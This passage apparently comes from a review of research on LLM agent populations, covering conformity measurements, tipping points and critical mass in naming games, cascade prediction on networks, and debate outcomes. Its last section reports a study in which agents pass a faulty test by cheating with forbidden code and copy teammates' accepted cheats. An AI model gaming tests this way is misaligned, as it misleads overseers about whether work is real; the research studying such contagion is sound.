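The slope J measures coupling, or how much an agent's answer shifts when its neighbours' answers change. H measures bias, the agent's leaning when its neighbours are evenly divided. The method needs only a record of what each agent saw and answered. In half of the runs, De Nobili also swapped the two labels throughout to check how far the agreement depended on the words themselves.

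Bias far exceeded coupling in all three models. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to real conformity, with a coupling J of about 0.35 and a bias H of about 2.8 at the lowest temperature. At these values, an agent still gives the favoured answer 94% of the time when all four of its neighbours hold the other one. The rule of De Marzo and colleagues has the same form, with a majority force β equal to 4J for four visible neighbours. In that rule, Llama's values correspond to a β of 1.4 and a bias of 2, far above the limit of about 0.11 below which mean-field theory allows two attractors. Raising the temperature weakened the bias, and agreement fell with it. De Nobili concludes that these changes are crossovers, not phase transitions.

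The effect of grid size supports this conclusion. At a phase transition in a standard two-dimensional magnet, the peak of the susceptibility grows as the grid's side length to the power 1.75, regardless of the microscopic details. De Nobili measured exponents of 1.02 for Llama, 1.75 for Phi-4 mini and 2.01 for Mistral. Phi-4 mini's exponent equals the magnet's, but this is the misleading match mentioned earlier, which came from agents with almost no coupling.

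Mistral's exponent of 2 is what a first-order transition would produce. The label swap explains it better than De Nobili's suggestion of ordinary random fluctuations in a biased group, because fluctuations of independent agents would keep the peak at a constant height as the group grows. Near the peak, Mistral's agents agreed almost completely under one labelling but reached an average opinion of only about 0.5 under the other. The formula for susceptibility multiplies the variance across all runs by the number of agents, so a constant gap between the two sets of runs makes the peak grow in proportion to the group. On the largest grid, this gap alone would give a peak of about 64, and De Nobili measured about 80.

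De Nobili points out that if copies of one model agree because they share a bias, their consensus is no better evidence than one model's answer repeated many times.

The two lines of work need not conflict. De Nobili tested models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, while the strongest conformity in the 2025 experiment came from much larger ones. De Nobili also used the labels "yes" and "no". De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia avoided that pair because the preference for "yes" was too strong for label swapping to cancel. Their agents saw the whole group, while De Nobili's saw four neighbours, who can differ from the overall majority by chance. Running the same models with both prompts, and varying how many neighbours each agent sees, would show which of these differences matters most.

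### Ten thousand communities

Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models De Nobili studied, conforms much more clearly in a richer setting. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) simulated over 10,000 communities, most with 32 agents exchanging messages for eight rounds. The agents answered two-choice mathematics problems or responded to political statements, and each message gave a position and one reason for it. Each agent had its own expertise or personal profile, and its prompt separated messages from friendly and unfriendly connections.

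El and colleagues fitted a rule in which the log-odds of an agent's next opinion depend on the opinions of its friendly connections, those of its unfriendly connections, and its own bias, which varies with the agent's profile and the question. They scored predictions so that repeating each agent's last opinion earned 50%. The rule scored 75 to 86% across four small models. For Llama 3.1 8B, a version without interaction scored no better than chance, while the full rule scored 77 to 82%. Agents influenced one another here, so the weak coupling on De Nobili's grid is not a fixed property of the model.

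Friendly connections had a strong pull in every case. Unfriendly ones had a much weaker effect and clearly pushed agents away only for GPT-4o mini on political statements. As a result, communities tended toward consensus more than toward two opposing camps. The average opinion is close to zero both when agents are undecided and when they are firmly split, so El and colleagues also tracked the average squared opinion, which is high only when individual agents answer consistently. This measure rose over the rounds for every model and type of question.

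El and colleagues added an artificial temperature to the fitted rule to see where these communities sit relative to a critical point. A temperature of 1 represents the agents as measured. They simulated each community at 41 temperatures and estimated the critical temperature as the one at which the size of the majority fluctuated most. The critical temperature was above 1 on average for all four models and both types of question, which places the communities on the ordered side. But a peak in fluctuations at a single group size could also be a crossover, as De Nobili's results show, so the evidence for real influence between agents comes from the fitted couplings, not the peak.

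The same conformity had different effects on the two types of question. In mathematics, agents with the correct answer had more influence, and wrong majorities became correct more often than correct majorities became wrong. On political statements, three of the four models drifted to the right. Researchers may have to measure the biases behind such drifts separately for each set of questions, because in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), the weight that agents gave to messages carried over to new claims, but their biases did not.

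### Larger groups with more certain outcomes

In the experiments with k and z, larger groups had more difficulty agreeing. Flint, Aiello and colleagues found that larger groups can also become more predictable (*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, 2026). In their experiments, two randomly paired agents each choose one of two words, gaining 100 points if they match and losing 50 if they do not. Each agent's prompt describes only its last five encounters, so it does not get longer as the group grows.

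An agent that chooses between two words and remembers five encounters can be in only 1,365 states. Flint and colleagues recorded each model's probability of choosing either word in every state, then used these probabilities to run simulations without calling the model again. This let them study very large groups for four models (Qwen's QwQ-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) and 11 pairs of words.

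Interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in three ways. Some groups amplified a preference that single agents already had. Others developed a new one. Single GPT-4o agents had no preference between "White" and "African", but groups settled on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and practically all with 1,000. Groups could also reverse a preference. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

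A group can reverse its agents' initial bias because each agent's bias changes with its memory. In a simpler model where each agent's bias stays fixed, groups only amplify it. An agent's first choice, made before any encounter, does not predict how it will react after two failures to match or a run of successes, so groups of different language models with nearly the same initial preference can settle on opposite choices. Between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi-4 agents settled on "her", and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his".

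The group size at which every simulated consensus fell on the same word ranged from two agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen with "Black" and "White". City St George's, the London university where two of the researchers work, calls this size a tipping point, but the attractors in the mean-field equation do not depend on group size. Group size changes how much chance affects the outcome. A few chance matches early on can lead a small group to either word, but their effects cancel out in a large group. The equation has only one stable consensus for some word pairs. For others, both are stable, but the group's starting point leads to the favoured one.

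A group may not agree even when one word is certain to win. Large Llama groups often failed to settle on one word when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more". For "less" and "more", the equation shows that consensus on either word is unstable, so the group keeps using both.

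## How many agents it takes to tip a population, and whether that can be predicted

A population that has settled on a convention may abandon it if enough agents keep promoting another. Researchers study this with the naming game, the word-matching game used in the study of group size above. Agents earn points for matching their partner but not for agreement across the whole population, and the prompt does not mention a wider population.

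Agents settle on a shared word because they repeat what has just worked. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) gave Llama 3.1 70B agents a choice of two letters, M and Q. After matching their partner, agents repeated their letter about 99% of the time, and after a mismatch they switched about 97% of the time.

To measure critical mass, the researchers gave every agent a starting memory in which all recent encounters had matched on one letter. They then added committed agents that always chose the other letter, and looked for the smallest number of them that made the whole population switch.

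| Model | Agents | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

M is the stronger convention, meaning that populations without any memory settle on it more often. The 2% in the table is a single agent, the smallest possible committed group, while 67% is no longer a minority. The zero for Llama 3.1 70B means that agreement on Q is not an attractor, since the population drifts to M even with no committed agents. Most figures come from ten runs, but those for Llama 3 70B come from three, and in a population of 24 each agent is four percentage points.

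*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar game with people. Ten groups of 20 participants earned money for agreeing on a linguistic norm, and then confederates of the researchers joined in, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*. The critical mass was about 25%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's critical mass is close to this, but the table gives no reason to expect one typical figure for language models.

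### Why the direction of change matters

A simpler group shows where a critical mass comes from. Suppose that agents follow the majority with a majority force β, and that a share p of them is committed to the option counted as +1. The average opinion m comes to rest when

m = (1 − p) tanh(βm) + p.

At β = 2 and p = 0, one attractor lies at m = −0.96, where almost everyone holds the old convention. As p rises, this attractor and the unstable state approach each other, and at p ≈ 0.16 they merge in a saddle-node bifurcation. Above this critical mass, the only attractor left is the one for the committed agents' option. A bias of 0.1 toward that option lowers the critical mass to about 10%, and an equal bias against it raises the critical mass to about 22%. Stronger conformity also raises the critical mass, to about 24% at β = 3 with no bias.

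The asymmetry can be far larger in language-model populations. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, measured the critical mass in both directions for every pair among eight emotion words. In a population running on a distilled DeepSeek model, a committed 3% of agents could switch the population from one word to another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. For another pair, the figures were much closer, at 21% and 29%. For a third, the population changed by itself in one direction, and no committed group of any size could produce the reverse change. The critical mass therefore depends on the model and on which convention is replacing which, so a single figure for a population is misleading.

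The critical mass varied from run to run in small populations but settled at a fixed value for each pair as populations grew, so these thresholds do not depend on the population being small.

The critical mass needed to move a population from one word to another is sometimes lower if the population first adopts a third word. In some cases, this intermediate step made possible a change that would otherwise have needed a majority, or that no committed group could have achieved directly. However, fewer than 10% of routes through one intermediate word reduced the total commitment required, a smaller share than if the same thresholds were shuffled at random among the word pairs. The finding matters mainly for safety testing, because a convention that withstands every direct challenge may still be overturned indirectly.

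All these experiments let any agent meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) instead placed 10,000 simulated agents on networks. On the network with the most unequal numbers of connections, the median critical mass was 16% when the committed agents were placed at random, 3% when they were the best-connected agents and 35% when they were the least connected. For most of the four models, networks were easier to tip than fully mixed populations, so experiments with full mixing can overstate how robust a convention is.

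Committed agents do not always tip a group, however. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), where agents revise numerical opinions, committed agents mostly prevented agreement without winning the others over. The share of Llama groups that reached consensus fell from 100% to zero. With two other models, the average final opinion moved by only about 0.03. A critical mass measured in the naming game therefore cannot be relied on to predict tipping in groups that face a different task.

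### Predicting a cascade from one agent's answers

Flint and colleagues predicted the thresholds in *Indirect tipping* with a mean-field model whose main input is how an agent chooses in each possible state of its memory, and the predictions matched simulations. This kind of prediction is simplest when all agents face similar situations, which they don't on a social network, where some follow three accounts and others follow a hundred.

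Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, asked whether such differences matter. Their agents ran on Mistral 7B and played social-media users who try to maximise engagement. Each agent saw a political post and how many of its k contacts had shared it (m), then answered yes or no to sharing it. The researchers queried the model 200 times for each combination of m and k, with k up to 155. This gave them f(m, k), the probability that an agent shares the post on a single exposure when m of its k contacts have shared it.

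When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it with a probability of at most 1%. When 20 of 100 had, the probability was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. The fraction is the same in both cases, so the model must also be responding to the number of contacts who shared. But it does not respond to that number alone, because the number needed to make sharing more likely than not rose with the total number of contacts, from about 6 of 20 to 9 to 15 of 50 and 12 to 18 of 152. The number needed rises more slowly than the total, so the fraction needed falls. The measurements do not explain why the model behaves this way.

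Agents with many contacts also get more chances. An agent that declines decides again each time another contact shares, and no agent can withdraw a post. The probability of having shared by the time m contacts have done so is

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)].

If f were 10% at each of five exposures, for example, F would reach 41%.

Now let s be the share of agents that post at the start (the seed share), and q the probability that a link leads to an agent that eventually shares. Mean-field theory gives

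q = s + (1 − s) Σ w_k A_k(q).

Here w_k is the fraction of links that lead to an agent with k contacts. A_k(q) is the average of F(m, k) when each of that agent's other k − 1 contacts shares with probability q. The cascade stops at the smallest solution. On denser networks, raising s makes this solution merge with an unstable one and disappear, and the cascade jumps to most of the population.

Baumann and Starnini compared these predictions with full simulations of 1,000 language-model agents. They defined the tipping seed as the share of agents that must be seeded for a cascade to reach half the population. On random networks with an average of five contacts per agent, the predicted tipping seeds for the four posts ranged from 5.8% to 21.1%, and the observed ones from 5.9% to 20.6%. On networks with a few highly connected hubs, the predicted tipping seeds ranged from 4.4% to 13.3%, and the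 observed ones from 5.6% to 14.7%.

On sparse networks with two contacts on average, three of the posts spread gradually further as the seed grew, and only "Everybody should have the right to own a gun" tipped. An agent with three contacts shared that post 82% of the time after one contact had shared it, compared with at most 23% for the other posts. Each new sharer so triggered an average of 0.79 further sharers among agents that needed only one example. If that average had been above 1, a seed of any size could have started a cascade. Because it was below 1, the seed had to reach a minimum size, which was 1.6% in theory and about 3% in simulations that tested no seed below 2%.

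A prediction that ignored each agent's number of contacts (k) did much worse. It averaged the responses over all values of k, which implied that a seed of 1% or less would tip every network with hubs. Agents with ten or more contacts share more readily at a given fraction, and they supplied 94% of the values in the average but made up only 11% of the agents in those networks.

The full method's success is less surprising given that the agents had no memory and saw only the post, m and k, so f(m, k) described them completely. Baumann and Starnini acknowledge this, and also that they tested only one model and one prompt. Describing agents that remember past exchanges or read each other's arguments would require more measurements.

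### The harder case of a debate

Records of past debates seem to offer an easier way to find a tipping point. El and colleagues simulated mathematics communities, and groups that started with a larger share of correct agents ended up correct more often. For GPT-4o mini, the rate at which groups ended up correct crosses 50% when about 49% of agents start out correct, which looks like a tipping point.

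In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, Fukushima reanalysed 6,400 of these communities and found that the curve mostly reflects the difficulty of the questions. When a question is easy, more agents start with the correct answer and the group is more likely to end with it, even if the first does not cause the second. Differences between questions accounted for 50% to 99.5% of the variation in the share of agents that started out correct, depending on the model. Among groups given the same question, that share was only weakly related to the outcome. On one easy question, groups that started with 15% of agents correct reached the right answer in all 32 runs. Experimenters therefore have to assign the starting opinions to find a real tipping point.

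Fukushima did this with groups of 32 Llama 3.1 8B agents, which judged claims about the climate over eight rounds. The control parameter was how many of the 31 other agents each one read. Before running any group, Fukushima put 31,824 queries to single agents with randomly composed sets of messages. The answers approximately followed

ln[P/(1 − P)] = h + 0.42c − 0.57w,

where P is the probability of a correct answer, and c and w are the numbers of messages for the correct and the wrong side. The bias h was 0.725 on average, so an agent that read nothing leaned toward the correct answer.

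This rule implies that reading fewer messages can protect a group. If everyone else is wrong, an agent that reads ten messages answers correctly less than 1% of the time, so the wrong consensus sustains itself. An agent that reads three answers correctly about 27% of the time, which gives the group a chance to recover. Fukushima calculated that the wrong consensus would stop being an attractor once agents read fewer than 6.4 messages on average, and recorded this prediction before the group runs.

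The prediction failed. In 1,414 episodes (a supplementary table adds up to 1,404), the correct side won less than half the time from every starting share. Even when 24 of the 32 agents started correct, it won only 28% to 45% of the time. Reading less helped a little. Among groups that started mostly wrong, the share that ended wrong fell from 98% to 75% as the average number of messages read dropped from about ten to four, but the prediction required it to fall below 20%.

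The prediction failed mainly because of the bias toward the correct answer. When each claim in the single-agent tests had its own bias, the average was 0.94, which corresponds to a 72% chance of answering correctly without messages. For the four claims in the group experiment, the bias was only 0.16 to 0.55, or a 54% to 63% chance, which was too weak to offset the greater weight of messages for the wrong side. When Fukushima gave each claim its own bias and left the message weights unchanged, the model reproduced the wrong consensus. Fukushima made this calculation after the group runs, so it explains the failure but is not a successful prediction.

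The time limit contributed too. The figure of 6.4 applies to groups with unlimited time, and groups move slowly near a bifurcation. Even with the original bias, groups limited to eight rounds would have met the 20% criterion only at about five messages. But the time limit cannot explain the 75% rate of wrong endings at about four messages, where the original calculation predicted almost none.

The bias depended on each claim's wording, because Llama 3.1 8B tended to affirm whatever a claim asserted. When Fukushima rewrote the four false claims to state the opposite, groups that had ended mostly wrong now ended 98% to 100% correct. Llama 3.3 70B did not show the message-by-message part of this tendency, but Fukushima tested it only as a single agent.

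Using a second model, Qwen3 8B, Fukushima measured the bias for each claim that the groups would debate. Eight claims at two reading levels gave 16 conditions, and in 15 of them the single-agent measurements correctly indicated whether the group had one attractor or two. In the 11 bistable conditions, the predicted tipping point (the share of agents that must be correct at the start) differed from the observed one by 0.04 on average. Fukushima fixed the rule for choosing claims in advance but refined the estimation method later, so the test was not fully blind. It also confirmed a different kind of threshold from the one that failed. No experiment has yet shown a wrong consensus disappearing when agents read less.

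### Contagious cheating without a measured threshold

Some behaviour spreads between agents without any known critical mass. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave each agent a programming problem with one faulty test that it could pass only by cheating with forbidden code. Working alone, 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

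For GPT-4.1, a single accepted cheat was nearly enough to produce the full effect, raising cheating from 9% to 86%, and three raised it to 94%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The GPT-4.1 results show a steep change in individual agents' behaviour, but they do not show that a group has two attractors. A critical mass usually arises when agents wait to act until several others have. If one example is enough, a behaviour may spread from a single agent.

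Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Each of the other agents saw the previous code of six neighbours, with no label showing whether it had been accepted. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached 12% when they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

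The planted agent can't have caused all of this cheating. Its six neighbours made up about 3% of the 191 agents that were free to choose, but 11% of those agents cheated in the first round after its cheat. Seeing honest code fail can also prompt cheating. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail and no one cheat.

The study therefore shows contagion but does not establish a tipping point. Vaid planted one cheater in every network, so the results cannot show whether there is a share of cheaters below which cheating dies out and above which it takes over. The amount of cheating also depended heavily on the problem, since all 3,055 submissions on the other problem used in the networks followed the rule. The critical quantity may be the average number of further agents that each new cheater sets off, which Baumann and Starnini calculated for the gun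 post. If it exceeds 1, cheating can spread from a single agent and there is no critical mass. Measuring it would require counting the neighbours that each new cheater converts separately from the agents that start cheating on their own.
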